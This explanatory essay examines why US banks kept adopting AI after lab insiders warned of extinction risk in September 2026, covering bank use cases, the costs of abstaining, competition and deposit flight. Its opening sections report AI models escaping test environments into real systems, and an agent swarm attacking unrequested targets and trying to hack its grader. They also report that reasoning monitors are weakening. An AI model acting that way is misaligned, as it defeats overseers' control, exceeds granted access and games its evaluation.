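# Why banks kept adopting AI after the existential-risk warnings of September 2026

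## The warnings of September 2026 and where banks stood

On September 29, 2026, the trade newspaper American Banker reported that US banks were as enthusiastic about AI as ever, after a month of warnings from technology leaders that it could end humanity. In *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it*, Place (2026) reported that banks had embraced AI to cut costs and work more efficiently, and that they kept using it while the American public soured on it.

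Most of the people who gave the warnings worked for AI labs, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs' main products are generative AI models, which produce new text, computer code or images on request. The older AI that banks have used for decades mostly returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent.

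Labs train a language model by adjusting a huge set of numbers. A computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the step an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. Deployment means using an existing model. A bank that deploys a frontier model usually doesn't change the numbers. It sends an instruction, perhaps with a document attached, gets text back, and pays the supplier according to the volume of text. In a slowdown, labs would deliberately develop more capable models more slowly, but this would not take the models already on sale off the market.

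Many of the newer products are AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. When a spreadsheet has an error, a chatbot explains how to look for it, while an agent opens the file, finds the faulty formula, corrects it and checks the result. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), the company reported in early September 3.1 days of agent work for every day its researchers worked themselves. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

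### The warnings, September 6 to 13

Unease had been building since the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies paused some of their testing (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, Fortune, 2026). In July a group of AI company employees published an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Bankers also heard a warning at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve's yearly gathering in Wyoming, where the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier urged bank regulators to get ahead of the risks that AI poses to banks and markets (Crosman, *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*, September 1, 2026).

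On Sunday, September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter, argued for slowing down in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on the company's site. Based on results inside OpenAI, he expects AI to do more and more of the work of developing AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He sees the problem as alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, including in situations unlike those in its training.

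Pachocki described two methods that labs use to make models behave well, both with weaknesses. Rewarding a model for good behaviour works well on average, but the behaviour may not carry over to situations that the training did not cover. A lab can instead steer the model towards the well-behaved parts of the text it learned from, but later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to fit the objective. OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reported that this check is becoming less useful, in part because newer models can do a good deal without writing their reasoning down. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry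 had shared safety standards. He also gave the strongest counterargument he knew, that defenders will need much smarter models to protect themselves against other people's AI. OpenAI had released its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before.

The warning that reached the public came two days later, on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human). He added that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, most of it at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to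 predict text, so he had no special expertise in safety.

Colleagues who did have that expertise backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade". In the fullest version of the reply, quoted by the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Hubinger called the figure a personal view and admitted that Anthropic has no plan that is clearly on track. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported his concession that the company has no plan yet. Coxon's time span runs to about 2030 and Hubinger's to about 2036, but retellings often merged them.

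By September 11, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly told staff that the company was considering a slowdown in its most advanced work and wanted other labs to do the same, provided the government agreed that this would not break antitrust law. This account is secondhand, from Hof's *AI's existential crisis explodes but AI companies plunge ahead anyway* (2026). The antitrust condition matters because competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate laws against collusion. In an interview with Fortune, which the magazine advertised beneath Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), Altman said that safety standards were "not at a place" to push capabilities much further and that AI beyond human control was "absolutely" possible.

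Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed proposal on Saturday, September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI incident, which involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and had tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei granted that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

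Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access like an employee's so that they could check its safety practices. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators, an idea he took partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He stated explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably. On September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he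 disagreed. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Extinction, slowing down and hacking

Much of the public argument treated three separate claims as one. The first, that AI may cause human extinction, is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. The second, that labs should slow down, is a recommendation. The third, that current models are already dangerous in cybersecurity, is about the present, so anyone can check it against events. A person can consistently accept the claim about hacking and reject the one about extinction, and many people do.

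Existential risk is the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humans. The September case for it rested on the judgement of insiders. Hubinger knows as well as anyone how far alignment methods fall short, so the worry should be taken seriously, but the 10% is a personal estimate given without a calculation. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that a dangerous capability leads to extinction only if someone deploys the system, it defeats the safeguards, and it then kills everybody. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish the other steps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, went further and called the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd, though he accepted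 that AI already does harm and considered Coxon a useful source on what people inside the labs believe.

Coxon quit Anthropic and, according to paddo, left before any of his shares had vested. His case fits poorly with some sceptics' view that the labs' talk of doom is advertising, meant to make their products seem powerful.

The recommendation to slow down does not depend on a risk of extinction. Pachocki's argument holds if safety methods are merely falling behind capabilities, and Amodei's holds if a botnet could do very great damage. It is less clear what slowing down would involve. Coxon suggested that it might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wanted training to continue at a pace that leaves time for checks. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI puts self-improving AI ahead of areas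 such as mathematics when it decides what its models should get better at, and would have preferred the opposite. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he sees no reason to let the industry police itself.

The evidence on hacking is different because the break-ins actually happened. Pachocki said models were becoming superhuman at getting into and out of computer systems, and thought there was only a short time to secure critical ones. Of the three claims, this one matters soonest to a bank's daily business, even if every forecast of extinction turns out to be wrong.

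### Investors and the public

Chip shares fell on Monday, September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. By late morning in New York, Nvidia was down more than 3%, its competitors Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5% to 6%, and an index of semiconductor shares had lost almost 6%. Yet Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Roytburg's explanation is that Nvidia depends on what other companies spend on data centres. If progress slowed, Microsoft or Google could stop building, keep earning from the capacity they already had, and save the cash, as Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her. Luria doubted that any slowdown was under way, since no lab had announced a halt to training. The fall in chip shares is also a poor measure of fear about AI, because oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors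 increasingly expected a rise in interest rates that week. Still, the market could have fallen a long way if investors had lost confidence in AI. Hopes for AI had been the main driver of share gains over the previous year, according to *Slow the AI race?* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal.

Ordinary Americans were wary too. In an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, most adults said AI was developing too fast. People can hold that view without expecting extinction or objecting to a bank's fraud-detection software.

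### What banks already used AI for

At the start of September, large US banks were already using AI for fraud detection, customer assistants, document work, call centres and coding. Some of these uses are much older than others, and some rely much more on the AI labs.

Fraud detection is the oldest of banks' main uses of AI. Card issuers have scored payments with neural networks, an early relative of today's models, since the 1990s. The model, which doesn't need to be generative, learns from past payments known to be fraudulent or genuine. When a customer pays, it takes in the amount, the merchant, the place and the card's recent history, and returns a score within a fraction of a second. Above a certain score, the bank declines the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. The threshold is a business decision, because a lower one stops more fraud but also interrupts more genuine payments.

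Customer assistants came later. Bank of America launched Erica, the assistant in its mobile app, in 2018. Assistants of that generation match the customer's message to one of a fixed set of requests, fetch the balance or transaction from the bank's systems, and reply with wording the bank has prepared. A generative assistant writes a new reply each time, so it can handle questions nobody foresaw, but it can also tell a customer something false in fluent English. A bank therefore takes on more risk when it offers one to the public than when it gives one to its staff.

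Bank work involves reading loan agreements, account forms, regulatory filings and research notes. By 2017 JPMorgan Chase was using a program called COIN to read commercial loan agreements. In 2023 Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that answers questions using the bank's own research. Assistants like this typically search the bank's library for relevant passages and give them to the model with the question, and the model drafts an answer from them. The adviser can check the answer against the passages. Call centres use similar software, which turns the caller's speech into text, finds the policy that applies, and suggests a reply to the employee on the line. After the call it writes the summary that the employee would otherwise have typed.

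Banks first used agents for coding. They employ thousands of programmers and still run some very old software, part of it written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Early coding tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Later ones take a description of a fault or a feature, edit several files, run the tests and submit the result for review. In 2025 Goldman Sachs began testing Devin, an agent of this kind from the start-up Cognition. That year Morgan Stanley was using its own tool to turn old code into plain-English descriptions, which programmers could use to rewrite the code in a modern language.

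Banks depend largely on outside labs for generative AI. JPMorgan Chase's LLM Suite, which opened to staff in 2024, gives them access to models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs were seeking more of this business even as their own people warned of the dangers. On September 10, two days after Coxon resigned, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for Wall Street bankers, one of several new products Hof listed that week. Four days later, Bank of America chief executive Brian Moynihan and PNC Financial Services president Mark Wiedman acknowledged the public alarm and said their banks were working to control the risks (Place, 2026, *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears*).

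## What bank executives said, and whether their reasons hold

Moynihan and Wiedman were both due to speak to investors on September 14 at a Barclays conference in New York. PNC (2026) had announced that Wiedman and the bank's finance chief would speak at noon, and Bank of America (2026) had announced that Moynihan would speak an hour later. American Banker published its article about their response to the AI fears later that day, so they probably responded at the conference.

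Place described them as "calling for caution and calm" after a week of dire warnings. Both men acknowledged the alarm and promised to control the risks. A banker could do that while thinking that Coxon and Hubinger were wrong about extinction, or that they might be right but nothing his bank buys affects the danger. Neither view amounts to calling the warnings irrelevant.

Fifteen days later Place summed up the banks' approach as "full steam ahead". American Banker tagged that article with Bank of America, PNC and Citizens Financial, a regional bank based in Rhode Island. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, most of them small, so three large ones aren't a representative sample. But big banks buy far more AI than small ones, so their attitude matters most to the labs.

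On September 14, investors were more immediately worried about Bank of America's revenue. Moynihan expected investment banking fees to fall by at least 10% in the third quarter and trading revenue to stay flat, according to Reuters' *Bank of America CEO sees at least 10% drop in Q3* (2026). The bank's shares lost almost 6% during the day, the worst performance in the KBW index of bank shares, 杨 reported in *美银大跌6%！CEO称三季度交易收入趋平，投行收入不及预期* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A chief executive who has just disappointed investors about revenue has an obvious motive to protect any plan for lowering costs. Only the timing suggests that this motivated Moynihan, and he may have had other reasons.

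### The position Moynihan already held in July

Moynihan praised AI and warned about it within two days in July, well before Coxon resigned. On July 15, Bank of America's leaders credited greater use of AI with revenue growth and productivity gains in the second quarter (Crosman 2026, *Bank of America's Moynihan touts 'good economics' of AI*).

On July 16 Moynihan talked about the danger of AI models like Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had released in April only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In an interview covered in Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026), he said that such tools would greatly change the amount of security work a bank has to do and "how fast you have to take care of that". He added, "We are all working hard on it." A day earlier Jamie Dimon, chief executive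 of JPMorgan Chase, had compared opening Mythos to the public with handing ballistic missiles to individuals.

Bank of America was one of the selected organisations. It was using Mythos to test its systems, sharing the findings with other banks, and making sure its suppliers did the same kind of work, according to 鲍 in *美银CEO加入担忧行列，警告Mythos正威胁金融系统安全*, also on Wallstreetcn. In Anthropic's tests, the model had carried out 181 successful exploits without human help. An exploit is a working attack that uses a software flaw, and it is much harder to produce than a report of the flaw.

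By July, Moynihan already believed that a current model was dangerous to banks, and his bank responded by using that model. The September warnings added the forecast of extinction and the call for a slowdown. They mostly confirmed what he had been saying about hacking for two months, which helps explain why they changed so little at his bank.

### Which reasons the bankers gave

The bankers' statements contain two reasons for continuing to adopt AI. Bank of America's leaders said in July that AI pays, and Moynihan and Wiedman said in September that banks are working to control the risks. Moynihan also described using a frontier model for defence. He didn't present that as a reason to adopt AI generally, although it could be one.

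Other arguments for carrying on can be inferred from the banks' situation. The warnings are about training future models, while banks use present ones, which would stay on sale during a slowdown. A single bank that stopped buying would change nothing and would put itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. The labs that issued the warnings also keep selling their models. These arguments fit what the banks did, but they are not quotations from Moynihan or Wiedman.

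Later commitments to investors suggest a further motive. *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that by October Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank had built savings from AI into their plans, which gave investors a number to hold them to. Banks had previously talked about hours saved and numbers of users, according to the article. A bank that has promised to save money with an AI tool would break that promise by dropping it. This helps explain why a bank would continue, but it has no bearing on whether continuing is safe.

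### What a bank can control

When a bank says it controls the risks of AI, it can mean the risks from its own use. The bank decides which documents a model may see, whether an employee must approve an answer before a customer gets it, and whether an agent may change a record or only read it. These choices greatly affect the risk of wrong answers, leaked data and bad loans.

If Pachocki is right about alignment, the failure he fears would happen at a lab, during the training or testing of a new model, and no bank could prevent it by supervising its call-centre software. The bankers' assurance therefore doesn't address the risk raised in the September warnings, though it is a fair answer to customers who want to know whether AI will mishandle their accounts.

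Many banks fell short even on the smaller question. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, described a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found that most banks were not ready to stop or report a model that had gone out of control. The 72% figure covers banks in general, so it is weak evidence about Bank of America or PNC, which have far more staff for this work than a typical bank.

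The worries raised in banking in early October were also about what happens inside a bank. Campbell (2026) reports in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* that bank leaders and academics warned that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and make people's thinking more alike. A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user. If a manager who already wants to approve a risky loan asks whether it makes sense, the model may supply reasons to approve it. Bankers can study this danger and reduce it with rules and training, so it is not surprising that they pay attention to it.

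### Using a model and training one

The best argument for the banks is that using a model is different from developing one. A bank's requests usually leave the model unchanged, and under their standard business terms OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on what customers send, so the bank's use doesn't make future models more capable. Pachocki and Amodei asked labs to change how fast they improve models, but didn't ask customers to stop using existing ones.

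This argument works better for any single use of a model than for a bank's whole relationship with a lab, because the lab spends part of the bank's payments on developing the next model. Investors also look at sales to large companies when they decide how much more to lend or invest. A contract with a famous bank may therefore be worth more to a lab than the payments under it, since it suggests that other cautious institutions will buy too.

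Banks also don't stay with one model. Labs publish retirement dates for old models, and a bank that has built its document work around one of them has to move to a successor. Most would want to move anyway, since newer models do more. A bank that defends its AI use by pointing out that current models are fairly safe will need to make that judgement again for each new model. If the September warnings are right, the judgement gets harder each time, because the methods for checking models are falling behind.

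The distinction does not answer the claim about hacking, which Moynihan accepted in July and Dimon put more strongly. The argument for using AI against that threat is that a bank needs the same tools as its attackers. If a criminal can use a model to find a flaw in the bank's software overnight, the bank wants to have found it first. Pachocki himself gave a version of this as the best argument against slowing down.

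The defensive argument is strong but narrow. It justifies giving security staff the best available model, but it has little to do with using AI to write research notes or answer customers. Some of those uses make defence harder, because every agent with access to a bank's systems gives an attacker one more thing to trick or take over. A bank could accept the defensive argument in full and still adopt AI slowly outside security.

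### What a slowdown would leave on sale

A bank chief could fully agree with Amodei's essay and still keep buying AI. Neither Amodei's pacing nor even the temporary ban Coxon suggested would take away the models banks already have. On this reading, banks had no reason to fear a slowdown or to prepare for one by using less AI. They might benefit from one, since a model that stays the same for two years is easier to test than one that changes every few months.

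That holds if labs slow down as Amodei proposed, but governments can also act in ways that affect customers. Wallstreetcn reported in early July that the Trump administration was still keeping Mythos from institutions outside the United States. Any bank abroad that had planned its security work around the model would have had to do without it. After a serious incident, a government might well restrict a model that thousands of companies already use, because that is quicker than writing rules for training.

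A slowdown could also make a bank miss its forecasts, even if every current AI product stayed on sale. Suppose a bank has told investors that AI will save it $500 million a year by 2029, and has assumed that agents will by then handle work they can't do reliably in 2026. If models stopped improving, the bank would keep its existing savings but miss the rest. Banks that count only on what current models can do wouldn't have this problem, but the pace of progress at the labs matters more to a bank the more its plan depends on it.

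### One bank's share of the money

Numbers make it easier to judge the argument that one bank abstaining from AI changes nothing. The round figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular bank.

Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year on AI models that lower its other costs by $300 million, and the labs together take in $100 billion a year. If the bank stops using the models, it loses a net $200 million a year, while the labs lose at most 0.1% of their revenue.

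If the labs' revenue is doubling every year, they make up a 0.1% loss in about half a day. If it is growing only 20% a year, they need about two days. So if development speed depends on revenue alone, the bank has paid $200 million to delay the next generation of models by between half a day and two days.

The delay could be even smaller. Investors may replace the lost revenue. Labs are also often short of computing capacity, and a departing customer frees some up. The lab can sell that capacity to another customer or give it to its own researchers. If the researchers get it, the boycott would briefly speed up the work it was meant to slow.

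A very small effect can matter when the stakes are high enough, though most people would conclude that the bank should keep its $200 million. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring tiny chances among the common mistakes in moral reasoning. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that delaying advanced AI by a full year would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Then half a day would lower it by about 1 in 69,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 115,000 lives on average, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. By comparison, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a single death at more than $10 million.

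The 115,000 figure shouldn't be taken seriously as an estimate. It depends on an invented number for the benefit of a year's delay, and on the assumptions that less revenue slows development and that slower development reduces the danger. The benefit disappears if investors replace the lost money, and the danger might grow if a careful lab loses customers while a careless one keeps them. The calculation does show that the bank's small size doesn't settle the disagreement, which depends on whether withdrawing money from the labs would make AI safer at all. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would.

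The calculation also shows why a bank would be unlikely to stop even if its chief executive believed in the benefit. The bank's shareholders would bear the whole cost, while the benefit would go to everyone on Earth. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and the group ends up worse off than if all had held back. Carbon emissions are the usual example.

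A bank could also stop only in part, which the illustration has not yet considered. In June, PNC was already trying to depend less on technology companies, according to *Why PNC is building its own 'AI factory'* (Place, 2026). The bank was building more of its own AI infrastructure, partly to protect itself from rising costs, its chief executive, Bill Demchak, said. In the illustration, a bank that moved half its AI work onto models it ran itself would pay the labs $50 million a year less and might keep most of its savings. PNC's stated motives had nothing to do with existential risk, but its plan suggests that a bank can cut its payments to the labs without giving up AI.

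### Competition between banks

A bank that stops using AI also has to think about rivals that don't. Banks sell mostly similar products, and customers compare prices. If every other bank lowers its costs, some of the savings will reach customers as lower fees or better interest rates, and a bank with higher costs must match those prices or lose business.

Suppose, in the same illustration, that when all banks use the models, competition forces each of them to pass $150 million of its $200 million gain on to customers. A bank that doesn't use the models still has to match the lower prices. The table shows one bank's yearly result compared with a world in which no bank uses the models.

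| | Rivals don't use the models | Rivals use the models |
|---|---|---|
| This bank uses them | $200 million gain | $50 million gain |
| This bank doesn't | No change | $150 million loss |

Each bank adopts the models because using them leaves it $200 million better off, whatever its rivals do. But if all the banks adopt them, each keeps only $50 million, so giving up the models together would cost each bank a quarter of what it would cost to give them up alone. Customers would lose the lower prices, however. If fast AI development does more than $50 million of damage a year to each bank, for example through hacking, and abstaining together would prevent it, then all the banks would be better off abstaining, though each would still be tempted to use the models.

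This reasoning has led bankers into trouble before. In July 2007 Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that while the music was playing his bank had to keep dancing. He meant that Citigroup couldn't stop financing risky company takeovers while its competitors continued. He was probably right about the competitive pressure, which explained what each bank was doing but didn't make it safe for the banking system. Prince resigned that November, as Citigroup's losses on mortgage investments mounted.

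The comparison is limited because excessive lending directly caused banks' losses in 2007 and 2008, whereas a bank's use of AI contributes only indirectly, and perhaps hardly at all, to what labs develop.

A more practical objection is that pressure from rivals is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to uses of AI that save money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI in regulated industries*, reported that Hari Gopalkrishnan, who runs technology at Bank of America, thinks companies reach for AI too soon. If he is right, a bank can turn down a particular use without falling behind, because a rival that adopted it may have gained nothing. Even if Bank of America is enthusiastic about AI in general, it may still reject many of the uses its staff propose.

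### The labs' own sales

A banker might understandably dismiss a warning from a company that is still trying to sell him the product, and see little reason to be more cautious than the supplier. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and its ChatGPT for Wall Street bankers within days of Pachocki's essay.

But the labs would be selling AI whether or not the warnings were true, so the fact that they sell it isn't evidence either way. Coxon complained that they are racing each other despite the danger, and a lab in a race can't easily give up revenue, for much the same reason that a bank can't easily give up savings. A banker who trusts the labs' sales teams over their safety researchers is trusting the group with more reason to be biased.

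The lab that sells GPT-6 Astra has judged it fit for customers to use, and the lab's reputation and legal position suffer if that judgment is wrong. The sales are therefore moderately good evidence that a bank can use the model to draft research notes without disaster, but they have almost no bearing on what a model two generations later might do.

### What the largest banks could do together

Twenty banks like the one in the illustration would supply 2% of the labs' revenue. If all of them stopped buying, and revenue was doubling every year, the delay would grow from half a day to about eleven days. If the whole financial industry supplied a tenth of the revenue and stopped buying, the delay would be about eight weeks. These figures assume that no other customer or investor makes up the difference. Each bank would lose less by abstaining if the others did too, and the delay would be longer,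 but it would still be small. Banks can't bring about a slowdown by refusing to buy, because they are only some of the labs' customers.

Big customers usually achieve more by setting conditions. The largest banks could tell every lab that they will buy only from suppliers that let outside evaluators check their safety practices, report serious incidents quickly, and give notice before replacing a model. Amodei has already committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, so this demand would mostly put pressure on its competitors. The banks would lose very little, because they would keep their savings as long as the labs agreed. A lab that has just launched a product for Wall Street would find it hard to refuse if most of the banks there made the same demand.

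Such a demand would also help the banks, which already have to check the suppliers they depend on. Regardless of one's views on extinction risk, a lab that hides its failures is a bad supplier.

Antitrust law is one obstacle, as it was for the slowdown that Altman considered, because a court could treat a joint refusal to buy as an illegal boycott. Competitors have more freedom to agree on safety standards, especially if each remains free to buy what it likes, but their lawyers would still want reassurance from the government. Banks could partly avoid the problem by deciding separately. If one large bank published its conditions, others could copy them without any agreement.

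Banks recently tried acting together on climate change, and the effort did not last. In 2021 banks from many countries founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to bring the emissions they finance into line with climate goals. Republican politicians in the United States attacked it, partly on antitrust grounds. The six largest US banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. It had asked its members to accept a cost for a benefit that everyone would share, and that cost rose once the political mood changed. Setting safety conditions for AI suppliers would be less of a burden on banks, and the public's unease about AI might make the conditions popular. Still, the episode gives reason to doubt that banks would keep acting together for long if the conditions started to cost them money.

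### The deposit dispute of June 2026

Three months before the warnings, bankers had argued about a different danger from AI, this one to their profits. Customers keep a lot of money in accounts that pay little or no interest. The bank earns more by lending or investing that money than it pays customers, and the difference is part of its net interest income. AI agents could reduce that income. A customer might tell an agent to keep enough in the account for the month's bills and move the rest to wherever it earns the most. Few people bother to do this themselves, but an agent could do it every night.

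If a customer leaves $10,000 in an account that pays nothing and the bank earns 4% on it, the bank makes $400 a year before costs. If a million such customers let agents move that money elsewhere, the bank loses $400 million a year in income and has to find $10 billion of other funding, probably at a much higher interest rate. On September 14, in the same appearance in which he disappointed investors about fees, Moynihan said he felt very good about Bank of America's forecast for net interest income, as 杨 reported. The bank expected growth near the top of a 6% to 8% range in 2026. A forecast like that depends on most customers leaving their deposits where they are.

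In June, Demchak and other bankers dismissed the idea that AI agents would move customers' deposits. It was reasonable to doubt it, because people rarely change banks, even when they could earn more interest elsewhere. Their salary and bills go through one account, and many would hesitate to let software move their savings.

There was also reason to take it seriously. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, many of them from their phones, and the bank failed the next morning. Most were businesses with far more on deposit than the government insures, so they had a stronger motive to withdraw than an ordinary saver. But the run showed how quickly customers can move their deposits when doing so is easy.

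That June, two industry leaders raised a further problem at American Banker's digital banking conference. They said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer, as Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A bank's security system typically checks whether the person logging in is the customer. When a customer has willingly given an agent the password, the customer is not the one logging in, yet no fraud has taken place. Letting the agent in may also let in a criminal's agent that behaves the same way, while keeping all agents out turns away paying customers.

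By October banks were treating the matter as real. PNC now believed that technology was making it easier for clients to move deposits to earn higher interest, and that banks had to compete by offering them something better, according to PYMNTS's *PNC Combats AI-Enabled Deposit Flight With Better Tech and Service* (2026). Four days later, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the biggest US banks had adopted the same policy within a week, letting outside agents look at a customer's account but not move money on their own.

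The banks had a good reason to block the agents because their fraud controls were weak, but blocking them also protected the banks' cheap deposits. Both motives probably played a part. The decision to block agents makes the June prediction hard to judge. If agents move few deposits over the next year, Demchak and the others will have been right about the outcome, but partly because banks blocked the agents. The October reporting also doesn't establish that agents had already taken much money out of any bank.

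The bankers' confidence in September is weak evidence about where AI is going. Demchak runs one of the largest US banks and knows deposits as well as anyone, yet within four months his bank was responding publicly to something he had dismissed. Their confidence is even weaker evidence about extinction, on which they have no special knowledge. The October decision also weakens the argument that competition leaves banks no choice. Some customers would like their agents to move money, and a bank that allowed it could have won them from the other three, but none of the four allowed it. Large banks can refuse a use of AI at the same time as their rivals when refusing protects their own income, but a slowdown at the labs would bring them no comparable benefit.

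## How AI is meant to lower a bank's costs

Bank of America's leaders said in July that AI was paying off, and bankers who kept adopting it through September mainly expected it to lower costs. An AI tool can shorten a task, but the bank benefits financially only when it pays somebody less or earns more with its existing staff.

An illustrative call centre has 1,000 employees. Each call takes ten minutes, including two that the employee spends typing a summary. The bank buys software that writes the summary, and the employee now needs only half a minute to check it. Each call then takes eight and a half minutes, so 850 people could handle the same calls. If each employee costs $60,000 a year, the spare time is worth up to $9 million a year. But the bank has not saved any money so far, because it still pays 1,000 salaries and now pays for the software too.

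### Turning spare time into money

The gentlest way to save the $9 million is attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If a fifth of the call centre's staff leave each year, the bank can stop hiring and get down to 850 employees in about nine months without dismissing anyone. The same saving would take much longer in a department where people stay for twenty years.

A bank can cut contractors more quickly than employees, because their contracts have end dates and it owes them no severance pay. Citizens started with contractors, and its chief information officer, Michael Ruttledge, said the bank was phasing out outside suppliers in its contact centre and in software engineering rather than its own staff, according to American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans*. Cutting contractors first also makes the tools easier to introduce, since employees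 are less likely to resist software that replaces somebody else.

A growing bank can handle more business without adding or cutting staff. Bank of America had as many employees in 2025 as in 2015, although Moynihan estimated that parts of the company had grown by 30% to 50%, according to the transcript of Bank of America's *BofA Securities Financial Services Conference* (2026). Over the same decade, it raised its yearly spending on technology development by about $2 billion. The consumer bank went from 100,000 people to 50,000, and from 6,000 branches to 3,700. Most of this happened as customers moved to phone apps, before generative AI was useful to banks. It is good evidence that a bank can use technology to hold down its staff numbers for many years, but we can learn little from it about frontier models.

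The spare time can also go into work that the bank wasn't doing before. People at Citizens typically review about 5% of call transcripts for accuracy and tone, and the bank has been testing AI agents that check every call. The extra checking may prevent some expensive mistakes, but it doesn't remove a salary, so it is only loosely a cost saving.

### Where the savings get lost

The time AI saves is often spread so thinly across employees that a bank can't easily cut jobs. Jane Fraser, Citi's chief executive, told analysts in October 2025 that automated code reviews were freeing about 100,000 hours of developers' time a week. American Banker reported that Citi had given AI agents to its 40,000 developers, so the saving comes to two and a half hours a week each, equivalent to 2,500 full-time jobs in total. To lower its wage bill, Citi would have to reorganise teams so that fifteen people do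 the work of sixteen. Otherwise the developers do other things with the time, which may well be valuable but doesn't save Citi money on wages. Nikhil Joshi, who runs technology for Citi's markets business, said that they spend it on business priorities.

Fraser's figure also looks high. The reviews had passed one million for the year by then, or roughly 25,000 a week if they came at an even pace, so each would have had to save about four hours. Many code reviews take less time than that. The pace was probably rising, which would lower the saving per review, but an estimate of hours saved depends heavily on assumptions about how long the work would have taken without the tool.

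Checking takes up more of the gain. Moynihan has named the memoranda that bankers write to propose a loan as work that AI could shorten. Suppose one takes an hour by hand. With AI, the banker spends five minutes on instructions and twenty on checking the draft, and has to write one memo in five from scratch anyway. The average saving is then

60 − 5 − 20 − (60 ÷ 5) = 23 minutes.

The model produces the draft in seconds, yet the bank saves only 38% of the banker's time. Drafts from better models need less rewriting, which is one reason banks want each new release. But better models don't necessarily reduce the time spent checking, because rare mistakes are harder to find than common ones.

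AI also costs banks money. In October 2025 Jamie Dimon said that JPMorgan, the largest US bank, was spending about $2 billion a year on AI and getting about $2 billion a year in benefits. On those figures, the bank was roughly breaking even after more than a decade of work on AI, though Dimon expected the benefits to grow.

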